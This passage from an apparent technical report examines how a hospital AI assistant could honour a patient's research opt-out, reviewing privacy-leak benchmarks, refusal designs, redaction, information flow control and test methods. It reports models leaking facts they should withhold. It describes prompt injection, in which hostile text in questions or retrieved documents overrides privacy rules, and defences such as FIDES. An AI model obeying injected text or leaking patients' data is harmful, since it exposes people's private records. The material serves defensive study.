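GPT-4o leaked least, but it also left out more than half of the information its messages needed. In many errors, the model chose the right subject but included too much about it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of those it should have withheld. Other errors are harder to explain, such as a message to an emergency department that mentioned a $3,500 bonus the model should have withheld.

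These violation rates are cumulative. If a single answer leaks a fact with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* answers leaks it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, and the rate reached 25.1% when it wrote each message five times. The cumulative rate is the relevant one for an opted-out patient because researchers keep asking questions. A model that leaks her passage in 1% of answers has a 63% chance of leaking it at least once in 100 answers.

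CI-Work tests agents that search a company's emails, chats and meeting notes before writing to somebody. Its 125 invented cases normally each have four items the recipient needs and four they shouldn't get. The nine models tested included at least one sensitive item in the message in 16% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it conveyed only 53% of the necessary items. GPT-5 conveyed 93% and leaked something in 28% of cases.

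Larger models did not reliably do better. On CIMemories, Qwen models improved with size up to a point and then levelled off, but on CI-Work the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often overlook the sensitive details in long documents, and so protect them by accident. Reasoning before answering reduced violations for a Qwen model on CIMemories, but raising GPT-5's reasoning effort on CI-Work barely helped.

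GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models would probably score better on both tests. But the newer models that Thornton and colleagues tried on court cases, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, were still unreliable.

### Instructions, separate checks and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Fu and colleagues tried two such instructions on GPT-5. One was a general request to withhold sensitive information. The other, which Lan and colleagues devised in 2025, has the model reason about the sender, the recipient and each item before it acts.

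| Instruction | Cases with a leak | Necessary items conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 93% |
| Withhold sensitive information | 21% | 81% |
| Reason about contextual integrity | 22% | 85% |

Both instructions removed about a quarter of the leaks or slightly less, but they also removed some useful content. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on PrivacyLens, where the reasoning prompt made models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet leak less but also become less helpful.

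An instruction can also state the exact rule, so the model doesn't have to guess the norms. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 55,000 database questions. Each user had one of four roles, which determined the tables and columns they could see. The model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

They compared three designs. In the first, one prompt contains the policy and the question, and the model both decides whether the question is permitted and writes the query. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the policy. The third fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on examples of permitted and refused questions.

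They scored refusals by combining precision *P*, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall *R*, the share of forbidden requests that the system refused:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table gives F1 scores for models that received no worked examples. Spider and BIRD are the two database collections, and BIRD has longer policies.

| Model | Spider, one prompt | Spider, separate check | BIRD, one prompt | BIRD, separate check |
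|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The separate check helped every model here, and the weakest gained most. But when the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini did better on both collections with one prompt than with a separate check. Even its good score of 0.88 on Spider corresponds to a recall of 0.86, which means the model let through about one forbidden request in seven.

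Fine-tuning produced the best result on Spider, where Mistral scored 0.93. But Klisura and colleagues had trained the model on Spider. On BIRD its score fell to 0.66, and 44% of its refusals blocked something the policy allowed. A hospital that trained a model on its own rules might see a similar fall whenever the rules or the records changed. All three designs scored lower on longer policies. The separate check's score fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones.

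An opt-out instruction could be short, since it only has to cover the patients whose passages the search found. The models tested were also small and are now dated. A more basic problem with relying on the model is that Klisura and colleagues produced the correct answers with ordinary code, which compared the columns each question needed with the columns each role could see. A program that can determine the correct answers can also enforce the rule, without making mistakes of judgement.

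Training can also target general judgement instead of a particular policy. Lan and colleagues taught contextual integrity through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs. *It Takes Two* (2026) uses a small Qwen model to compare this training with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. After 48 CIMemories tasks, the untrained model had leaked about 26% of the facts it should have withheld, the version trained with reinforcement learning about 21%, and the self-distilled version under 5%.

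This large improvement suggests that the poor scores above are not a fixed limit, but it may not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a harmless reason can damage its ability to tell necessary facts from inappropriate ones. A hospital that fine-tuned its model to handle local abbreviations would therefore have to test the model's privacy behaviour again.

### Changing the model's internal state

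Sun and colleagues intervene inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers gave models the same question and documents with and without a statement of the user's permissions, then compared the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, a hidden state has 3,584 numbers, but 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation that permissions caused. Correcting the hidden state along a few directions might therefore be enough to control what the model reveals.

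The method, PERMIT, first learns a matrix *R* that picks out those directions. It then changes the hidden state *h* as follows:

*z* = *Rh*

*h′* = *h* + *α* *R*ᵀ(*z′* − *z*)

Here *z* is the part of the hidden state that concerns permissions, *z′* is the same part after an adjustment learned for the user's permission level, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. The model still leaks if *α* is too small, and its answers get worse if *α* is too large. A value around 0.5 worked best.

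The test used about 16,000 medical and administrative documents and four roles, each with four permission levels. The leakage rate is the share of answers that contained information beyond the user's permission level. Answer quality is an F1 score for the facts in the answer.

| Method | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B | Quality, Llama | Quality, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 97% | 97% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
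| Rules in the prompt | 9% | 42% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| PERMIT | 0% | 2.5% | 0.83 | 0.80 |

PERMIT cut leakage far more than written rules did, without reducing quality. But Sun and colleagues varied which fields a user could see, whereas an opt-out depends on which patient a passage concerns. If a research search returned 20 passages and one was Mrs Dunne's, the correction would have to suppress hers and leave the other 19 alone, which they did not test. They offer no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as a supplement to access control.

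### Redacting passages before the model answers

Another design uses one model to clean the passages and a second to answer the question. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, let the data's owner write rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". It works in four steps:

1. During indexing, the system attaches each rule to the passages whose meaning is closest to it.
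2. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant passages and the rules attached to them.
3. A redaction model, which never receives the question, removes or rewrites whatever the rules cover.
4. The answering model receives the question and the redacted text.

The test used 20 invented articles and two small models. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeyed, and completeness measures how much of the permitted content it included. The last column shows the privacy score when the question contained text designed to override the rules.

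| Method | Privacy | Completeness | Privacy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the answering prompt | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Redaction by rewriting | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Redaction by deletion | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Deleting the sensitive words worked best, but answers still broke about one relevant rule in six.

The system attaches rules to passages by closeness in meaning, which works poorly for an opt-out. A rule about "Mrs Dunne" is not especially close to a paragraph about myocarditis that never names her. A hospital would have to attach the rule by patient number, and it could then withhold the passage without redacting anything.

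A redacted answer can also still reveal who it is about. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of a police database that hides the names of minor offenders. Someone who asks what a particular man did may be told that "a man" didn't pay for parking, and can guess who he is. Similarly, a researcher could ask about Mrs Dunne by name, and the search would find her passage before the redaction model removed the name.

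### Tests of purpose, role and secrecy

None of these studies changes only the purpose, as Mrs Dunne's treatment and paper requests do.

| Test | What changes from case to case | Same person and data? |
|---|---|---|
| Klisura and colleagues | The user's role | Same data, no individual patient |
| Sun and colleagues | Role and permission level | Not the point of the test |
| Al Masoud and colleagues | Which details are secret | No |
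| Fu and colleagues | Task and working relationship | No |
| Thornton and colleagues, court cases | Everything, including purpose | No |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Purpose and recipient together | Yes |

CIMemories comes fairly close, because it tests one person's facts across many purposes. But each task also has its own recipient, so a model could get every case right by learning what to tell landlords and loan officers, without considering purpose. That would not help when the same ward doctor is the recipient for two different purposes.

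*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its 2,150 cases, an agent uses several software tools to complete one task, and the same private fact may be necessary for one tool and forbidden for another. For example, a patient's symptom belongs in the clinical record but not in the payment system. On the invented workflows, nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, but all of them passed private facts to tools that didn't need them. With internal support tickets, they did so in 51% of the cases where they should have held a fact back. Here too, the destination changes along with the purpose. The agents also had to work out the limits themselves, because only the scoring program was given the policy.

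There is good evidence that models often misjudge who should receive a fact, but almost no evidence on whether a model can use a passage for one purpose and ignore it for another when the same person asks. A model might do this well, particularly if the doctor mentions the paper, but a hospital that relied on it today would be guessing.

### Hostile text and ordinary pressure

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can't always tell them apart. Text in a question or a retrieved document can therefore override the rules the hospital wrote. In the SD-RAG test, such text cut the privacy score of written rules from 0.50 to 0.20. In the PERMIT test, it raised leakage from 9% to 14% under written rules and from zero to 1% under PERMIT. Redaction is also vulnerable if the hostile text is in the documents, since the redaction model has to read them. Al Masoud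 and colleagues assumed that the documents contained no such text.

Honest users can have a similar effect. In CI-Work, leaks increased when users stressed that a task was important and asked GPT-5 to be thorough. When they also listed sources to consult, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and the messages conveyed slightly less of what the recipient needed. A doctor who types "include everything relevant from her notes" is unintentionally applying this kind of pressure.

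### What the model can add behind a gate

If the gate has removed the passages that the opt-out forbids, a mistake by the model can't release them. The model's judgement is then useful for problems the gate can't handle, provided that it can only withhold further information.

The clearest of these is the chat that moves from care to research, because the model is well placed to notice that a request for a case report is no longer about treatment. It could flag the request, and ordinary code could then hold the answer and ask the doctor what the report is for. The model would miss some requests, but without this check the assistant would write the report every time.

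In the research workspace, a redaction model could help protect people whom the labels miss, such as Mrs Dunne, who appears in her son's family history. If it deleted mentions of relatives and other patients, it would catch many such lines, and its prompt wouldn't need to list who has opted out.

The model is much less useful as a backup for the opt-out list. If Mrs Dunne's choice never reached the hospital, the gate releases her passage, and the model gets no instruction to withhold it, because its instructions come from the same list.

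The hospital should also not give the assistant in the clinical workspace a general instruction to withhold sensitive information. On CI-Work, such an instruction made GPT-5 omit more of the information the recipient needed, and on the ward, the assistant could omit Mrs Dunne's heart reaction.

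## What happens to information after retrieval

Even if the retrieval gate makes every decision correctly, Mrs Dunne's data can still end up in research. The gate controls access, meaning whether the assistant may read a passage to answer a particular question. Her opt-out restricts use, which includes whatever people and programs do with the passage afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that access control can only allow or deny access, while many users legitimately need continued access to sensitive data. The ward doctor is one of them. Similarly, the certificates in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* authorise an action but don't prove that later uses of the data fit the purpose.

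### From the treatment question to the paper

Suppose the assistant has answered the treatment question properly, using the passage about Mrs Dunne's myocarditis. The information can then reach the ward doctor's paper in at least six ways.

| Route | What remains after the treatment question | How it reaches the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The passage and the answer, still in the prompt | The doctor asks for a case report in the same chat |
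| Stored memory | A note such as "myocarditis, settled on steroids" | The assistant adds the note to a later chat about the paper |
| Saved summary | A file in the ward's shared folder | The indexing program treats it as a new document without a patient number, and a research search finds it |
| Log | The question, the passage and the answer | Somebody searches the logs for unusual cases |
| Another agent | A message containing the answer | A writing agent puts it in the draft |
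| Training data | The chat, kept as a training example | A later model reproduces details of the case |

The retrieval gate could stop only the saved summary, because it alone passes through the record index again. Checking the purpose of every request to the model deals with the chat history. For the rest, the stored material itself needs a label.

Assistants also tend to save more than the task requires. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Purpose IR*, describe a user who asks whether they have a meeting reminder. The assistant may have to read a message that includes a sender, a place and a phone number, but the answer is only yes or no. In 1,200 test cases with no safeguard, 24.7% of the saved outputs contained only what the task required. A memory of the treatment question could likewise keep the dates and drug names that make Mrs Dunne easy to recognise.

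Sharing a memory between users exposes more information. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that serve several people and measured how often information became visible where it shouldn't have been. Adding a shared store raised this rate from 11.0% to 36.5%, although the agents' work also became more complete. With a private memory for each user, the rate was 10.1%. Private memories wouldn't protect Mrs Dunne, though, because the same doctor asks both questions.

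### Carrying the restriction along

Information flow control is a method of attaching restrictions to data and keeping them attached as programs copy and combine the data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, contrasts it with checking data once at the source. For purposes, it would work like this:

1. Every passage starts with a set of allowed purposes.
2. When a program makes something new from several passages, the result gets only the purposes that all of them allow.
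3. Before the result goes anywhere, ordinary code checks that its set includes the purpose of the destination.

If *A*(*x*) is the set of purposes allowed for item *x*, and the assistant makes *z* from *n* sources, then:

*A*(*z*) = *A*(*x*₁) ∩ *A*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*x*ₙ)

Suppose a passage from Mrs Dunne's records can be used for care and billing, and a treatment guideline can be used for care, billing, research and planning. An answer based on both can be used only for care and billing, so the ward doctor can use it to choose her drugs, but the assistant can't put it in the research paper. If the doctor asks one question for both Mrs Dunne's care and the paper, the assistant can still answer it for her care while keeping the answer out of the paper.

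*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to people instead of purposes. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text made from both. The paper's method accepts any labels that form a lattice, which roughly means that any two labels have a well-defined combination. Sets of purposes meet this condition.

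The system should label each answer, like each passage, with its sources' patient numbers rather than a copy of those sources' permissions, so that a later opt-out also applies to old answers.

The purposes must not be too narrow. If each record allowed only "care of this patient", the records on a handover sheet covering 20 patients would have no purpose in common, and the night staff couldn't read it. The hospital has to treat "direct care" as a single purpose here and use its care-relationship check to decide who may open the sheet.

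Language models make the second step imprecise. Programmers can trace which inputs went into an ordinary program's result, but nobody can yet do this reliably for text a model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, one can only assume the output carries the restrictions of everything in the prompt. If the doctor asks about a drug's standard dose while Mrs Dunne's passage is still in the chat, the answer becomes care-only even though it has nothing to do with her.

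Costa and colleagues describe a less strict approach from earlier work. A program estimates which parts of the prompt influenced the answer, then has the model answer again using only those parts. If the second prompt leaves out Mrs Dunne's passage, the new answer doesn't need her restriction.

Tracking also misses some indirect clues. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant reads Mrs Dunne's record and then opens three articles on myocarditis, someone who sees which articles it opened could guess at her diagnosis.

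### How quickly restrictions spread

Restrictions accumulate as programs combine data, which engineers call label creep. If 5% of patients have opted out at random, the chance that a summary of *n* patients' records includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of patients have opted out of research, the chance that a summary includes at least one of their records is 23% for five records, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. For 200 records it is about 99.996%, so almost no summary of that size would be available for research. If 40% have opted out, the chance is 92% even for a summary of five records. The real figures will be somewhat lower if opted-out patients cluster together, for example in families or on particular wards.

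The hospital rarely has to use the restricted summary. If a researcher wants something the wards have already produced for care, the assistant can make a new version from the original records under the research purpose. The retrieval gate then leaves out about ten of the 200 patients, and the researcher gets a summary of the rest. This takes some computing time and may introduce a little bias, but it is much better than losing all 200 patients.

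### Releasing a result from the restriction

Sometimes the result no longer reveals anything about an individual, so keeping the restriction serves no purpose. Removing the restriction is called declassification, or reclassification at Meta. England's opt-out doesn't cover anonymised data, so a hospital may release a count that includes Mrs Dunne if nobody could learn anything about her from it.

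A count that seems safe on its own can reveal a patient's treatment when combined with another. Suppose the assistant reports that 168 of 200 patients with myocarditis got steroids within a day, and that the figure was 167 of 199 without Mrs Dunne. Anyone who sees both counts can work out that she got steroids within a day. A count that covered only Mrs Dunne would reveal this directly.

Differential privacy gives a precise way to limit this. It adds random noise to a result so that the result would be almost as likely without any one patient. For two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ by one patient, and any set *S* of possible results, the method *M* must satisfy:

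Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, including Mrs Dunne raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. The usual method for a single count then has an average error of 10 patients, which is tolerable in a study of 2,000 people but makes a count of 20 useless. Each additional count released from the same records weakens the protection.

Text is harder to release safely than numbers. A summary of 200 records may well include the most striking case, which could be Mrs Dunne's. Costa and colleagues suggest limiting the form of an answer, since a yes or no carries far less information than free text. That works well against hidden instructions, their main concern, but a yes or no can still reveal whether Mrs Dunne had myocarditis.

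The hospital's data protection staff should decide which kinds of result, such as counts above a certain size, may lose the restriction. Ordinary code can then apply their ruling, and a person can review anything else. The hospital shouldn't leave this decision to the doctor who wants to publish or to a model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate call to a language model releases text if it classifies the text as unrelated to the protected records. That test is suitably narrow, but one misclassification would release the data.

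An approval also needs limits. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does not let its agent ask for data to be declassified in general. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that whether declassification is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve individual actions instead. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) similarly makes each approval valid for one exact action and leaves the session's restrictions unchanged. If data protection staff approved the export of one table for the doctor's paper, the assistant would need a new approval to export another.

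### Purpose labels in ordinary programs

*Language-Based Enforcement of Privacy Policies* (Hayati and Abadi, 2004) tracks purposes through software using Jif, a version of the Java programming language in which each variable has a label. The labels represent purposes. In one example, a function counts visits to a website for web administration, and a programmer tries to store the count in a variable labelled "marketing". Because the labels are incompatible, Jif reports an error, usually before anyone runs the program.

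Hayati and Abadi also allowed purposes to have sub-purposes and added labels for how long data may be kept. A value marked "no retention" can't go into a variable marked "indefinitely". A similar rule could stop an assistant from storing a temporary passage in permanent memory.

Their method can't verify that the labels are true. A part of the program labeled "Statistics" may do things that aren't statistics, and a programmer may declassify data that should stay restricted. But an auditor can concentrate on the few places where code is labeled or data is declassified, instead of reading all the code. They left open whether the method would suit large software projects.

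### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta has since built a system of this kind called Policy Zones. Meta (2024) explains that it had previously relied on checks at each point where a program used data, but these required frequent audits as the code changed and did not scale across dozens of systems.

Meta's example is a rule that "banana data" may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. A web request reads from the banana database and writes to two logs. To apply the rule, engineers:

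1. label the database as banana data
2. label the web request too, so that everything it does falls inside a "zone"
3. look at the writes the system flags, label one log as banana data, and remove the banana data from what goes to the other
4. switch the zone from recording violations to blocking them.

If a programmer later adds code that writes to an unlabelled log, the system blocks the write. A hospital could use the same procedure to keep passages retrieved for care out of general-purpose logs.

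Meta (2025) gives the basic principle that data derived from a source must be at least as restricted as the source. A model trained on restricted data also inherits the restriction. For most processing in Meta's data warehouse, a program reads each database query, identifies the tables the query uses and produces, and checks the data flow before the query runs. Some rules also require a check that the user has agreed to the purpose. Meta reports tens of millions of data flows a day and trillions of consent checks an hour.

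This is strong evidence that purpose tracking can work at a very large scale, and it is the closest any of these systems comes to consent. However, Meta is describing its own product and gives no error rates. Integration also took years, and a single complicated requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

Label creep was a problem for Meta too. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists label creep and reclassification among the main challenges. Meta lets engineers stop a label from spreading only under rules specific to that label, which may require differential privacy or expert review.

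Meta's Policy Zones works best when software can determine a query's inputs and outputs from its text. Meta has more difficulty with code in general-purpose languages, and for some of it has gone back to keeping data for different purposes apart. A language model is even harder to trace, so a hospital should probably also keep data for different purposes apart.

### Flow control in AI agents

Costa and colleagues applied information flow control to agents in a system called FIDES. They wanted to stop prompt injection, in which hostile text in an email or web page takes over an agent. FIDES works in four steps:

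1. When a tool returns data, ordinary code labels the data with who may read it and whether it is trustworthy.
2. If the label is stricter than the conversation's, the code hides the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the hidden data when the task requires it and puts its answer in another variable.
4. Before each action, the code checks the labels against a policy and blocks the action if it doesn't comply.

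They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

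The checks stopped every attack that broke the policy, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Kolluri and colleagues reduced the loss further by telling the agent about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini, this raised the share of tasks completed without human approval from 50.1% to 59.1%.

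Memory makes the problem harder because a restriction has to last from one conversation to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label. The planning model sees only a description of the stored result, and when a later task uses the result, SPA restores its original label. Flow control cut task success from 53.0% to 29.0% on single requests, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on tasks spread over several requests. In a hospital, the descriptions would also need protection, since one such as "summary of Mrs Dunne's myocarditis" reveals her diagnosis.

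These losses are probably larger than those an opt-out would cause. Girrens and Wang attribute theirs mainly to checks on trustworthiness, which block an agent from acting on information from outside sources. Costa and colleagues likewise hid data from the planning model only when it was untrustworthy, not when it was confidential. An opt-out doesn't require a hospital to treat its own records as untrustworthy.

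Chen, Zhao and colleagues' system, also called Purpose IR, controls what an agent may save. It turns the user's request into a small program that specifies which facts may remain when the task is done, and ordinary code discards the rest. On their 1,200 cases, they compared it with FIDES and with no safeguard:

| Method | Saved outputs with no unauthorised content | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
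| No safeguard | 24.7% | 80.5% |
| FIDES | 99.1% | 55.9% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% |

So strict limits on what an agent saves don't have to make it less useful. But "purpose" here means the task the user requested. For the treatment question, Purpose IR might save only "heart reaction, steroids helped", which is less than the whole passage, but Mrs Dunne has refused to let researchers use even that.

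None of these agent systems has been tested on consent purposes. FIDES and APPA label data by who may read it and how trustworthy it is, while SPA labels it by confidentiality and trustworthiness. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that no benchmark applies a single stated privacy policy everywhere an agent handles data. A test of Mrs Dunne's opt-out would need to do that, because her data could leak through any of the six routes.

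### Separate sessions and memories

A critic could reasonably argue that strict tracking makes an assistant useless, because after a few days on the ward its memory would contain information from several opted-out patients, and every answer could be used only for care.

However, a care-only label hardly restricts the ward doctor, because it allows everything the doctor does in the clinical workspace to treat patients. The restriction matters only when something moves from care to research. The hospital can therefore give each workspace its own sessions, memory, saved files and logs, and require a fresh check before anything moves from care to research. A research opt-out doesn't stop information from moving the other way, so the ward doctor could still read a research summary while treating somebody.

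Caches, which store recent answers so that a program can reuse them, need the same separation. If the ward doctor and a researcher ask the same question, a shared cache could give the researcher the doctor's answer without a search. The program should store the purpose with each answer and reuse the answer only for that purpose.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this arrangement in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated groups of agents passing information to one another and counted how many steps received a sensitive label. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, instead of distributing them at random, reduced the count in every layout they tried. The count never fell to zero, so they conclude that systems also need a way to declassify data. Their simulation did not include language models or represent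 consent.

For brief crossings between purposes, Kravchenko and colleagues' agent can open a temporary side session, read restricted data there, and return to the main session without bringing the restriction back. Across their tests, it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Suppose Mrs Dunne's doctor is working on the paper and urgently needs to know her steroid dose. The assistant could open a side session for care, show the dose on the screen, and add nothing to the research session.

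Separation slows some work. The doctor has to switch workspaces, and the assistant can't use anything it remembers from the ward when helping with the paper. But so few of Scout's tasks were for research that most users would seldom notice the delay. Label tracking is still useful, mainly for files and messages that move between workspaces.

### When a patient changes her mind

Suppose a researcher lawfully retrieved Mrs Dunne's passage in February, the month before she opted out. The hospital doesn't have to recall what it already disclosed, but each search or answer that draws on the passage after her opt-out seems to be a new use. The hospital therefore has to find what the assistant made from her passage.

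| Where her data are | What the hospital should do | Can it undo the earlier use? |
|---|---|---|
| Main index | Keep the passages for care and exclude them from research searches | Not needed |
| Separate research index | Delete her passages and their vectors | Yes |
| Cached research answers | Delete any that used her passages | Yes, if the cache records its sources |
| Research memories and summaries | Delete them and make new ones without her | Mostly |
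| Clinical memories and summaries | Keep them for her care | Not needed |
| Logs | Keep them for audits and block other uses | Not needed |
| Backups | Let them expire, and repeat the deletions after restoring one | Eventually |
| Fine-tuned research model | Retire it, or retrain it without her | Only by retraining |
| Files sent elsewhere | Ask the recipients to delete them | Often not |
| Published papers | Usually nothing | No |

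The hospital can do most of this quickly if it stores every item with the patient numbers of its sources. Without them, somebody would have to search for Mrs Dunne by name, and would miss a summary that mentions only "a woman with steroid-responsive myocarditis". In research sessions that are still open, the program can look up everyone whose passages are in the prompt before each new answer, and restart the session without Mrs Dunne's passages if she has opted out.

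Deleting a memory may not remove everything the assistant learned from it. If the assistant had combined a note about Mrs Dunne with notes about other patients, her details could survive in the combined version. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, mentions a benchmark called MEME that checks whether deleted facts still affect an agent's answers. A hospital could run a similar check with its fictitious patient by opting her out, deleting her data from the research memory, and asking questions that could be answered only from her record.

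A fine-tuned model is the hardest case because it has no entry for Mrs Dunne to delete. Researchers have proposed machine unlearning methods to remove the influence of particular examples from a model, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. Retraining without those examples is more certain but slow. At about five new opt-outs a day, a hospital that retrained its model monthly could have around 150 opted-out people in the training data by the end of each month. Training isn't direct care, so the hospital shouldn't assume that it can use chats from the ward for it. The simplest policy is to train on no patient data.

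Software can do little once data leave the hospital's systems. Brinkhege and Menon note that usage control can include withdrawing permission while somebody is still using the data, but that once the data have left, technical control is limited and contracts and audits have to take over. If the ward doctor had published Mrs Dunne's case in February, the journal's readers would still have it. The hospital should tell patients about this limit when they opt out.

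## Measuring whether the restriction was honoured

A hospital with labels, a purpose for each request and a retrieval gate still has to measure how often they work together. It needs two error rates, both based on decisions about one request and one patient's data. Among decisions where release was forbidden, the wrongful release rate is the share in which the assistant released the data anyway. Among decisions where release was allowed, the wrongful refusal rate is the share in which it withheld the data.

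### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 2% of an assistant's decisions concern research and 5% of patients have opted out of research. Of 100,000 decisions, 98,000 concern care, 1,900 concern research on patients who haven't opted out, and only 100 are forbidden.

| Design | Accuracy | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate at all | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that is wrong 1% of the time, in both directions | 99.0% | 1% | 1% |
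| Refuse all research | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |

Accuracy can mislead, because the most accurate design ignores every opt-out. The wrongful refusal rate can mislead too. Refusing all research gives a rate of only 1.9%, although no permitted study gets any data. The gate in the middle row has a lower rate, but 980 of its 999 wrongful refusals are to people providing care. The hospital should therefore report refusals separately for care and for research. Brinkhege and Menon plan a similar breakdown for their own design, reporting how many permitted questions it answers for each purpose and how good the answers are.

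### Changing only the purpose

The published tests of language models changed the recipient or the data along with the purpose. A hospital can isolate purpose by using invented patients:

1. Staff create pairs of invented patients with the same medical history, and register an opt-out for one patient in each pair through the route that real patients use.
2. They give each patient a marked fact that appears nowhere else, such as an odd steroid dose of 73 mg. A different marked fact goes into each letter, scan and meeting note, so that a leak can be traced to its source.
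3. One user, who belongs to both the ward team and a research project to which the opt-out applies, asks the same question in two new sessions, once for care and once for the project.
4. A program searches the prompts and the answers for the marked facts.

| Invented patient | Question asked for care | Question asked for research |
|---|---|---|
| Opted out | Fact must appear | Fact must not appear |
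| Not opted out | Fact must appear | Fact must appear |

The patient without an opt-out is a control. If the search is too poor to find either passage, the control patient's fact will be missing as well as the opted-out patient's, so staff will know not to credit the gate for the omission. Staff should also run the test once with the gate switched off. If nothing leaks then, the test can't detect a broken gate.

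Searching the prompt matters because it catches passages that got past the gate but don't appear in the answer. These are still failures of the gate, and a slightly different question might have revealed the information. Answers are harder to check because a model can paraphrase, turning "73 mg" into "a fairly high dose". Brinkhege and Menon plan to count paraphrased disclosures as well as exact ones, and to have at least two people judge a sample of answers.

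So far the workspace has set the purpose, so the test measures only how the system behaves when it has the correct purpose. To test whether the system identifies the purpose correctly, the tester stays in the clinical workspace and changes the conversation, mentioning treatment in one session and a paper in the other. The hospital should report these results separately, because a misjudged purpose and a faulty gate need different fixes.

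Control patients could end up in real studies, so most of this testing should be done on a full copy of the system. The opted-out patients can stay in the live system permanently, like the fictitious patient in the hospital's daily check.

### Long chats, withdrawn consent and saved summaries

The same marked facts can test what happens over time.

| Test | First step | Second step | Correct result |
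|---|---|---|---|
| Long chat | A doctor gets the fact by asking about treatment | After 1, 10 or 50 more messages, the doctor asks for a case report | The report leaves the fact out, but a new treatment question still gets it |
| New opt-out | A research search finds the fact | The patient opts out, and the tester repeats the search every hour | The fact disappears within the time the hospital has promised |
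| Cancelled opt-out | A research search correctly misses the fact | The patient cancels the opt-out | The fact appears |
| Saved summary | The assistant saves a handover summary containing the fact | A night doctor and a researcher each search for it | Only the night doctor gets it |

The tests of new and cancelled opt-outs show how long each change takes to apply, as well as whether it applies. The hospital should publish the longest delay it saw, because an average would hide a patient whose opt-out took three weeks. It should also test a new opt-out in a research session that was already open, where the restricted passage may still be in the prompt.

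### How many trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 trials produce no violations, the upper limit on the true violation rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, 300 trials without a violation would happen less than 5% of the time.

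| Trials, no failures | Failure rate could still be | Releases a day that would allow, at 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 1,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

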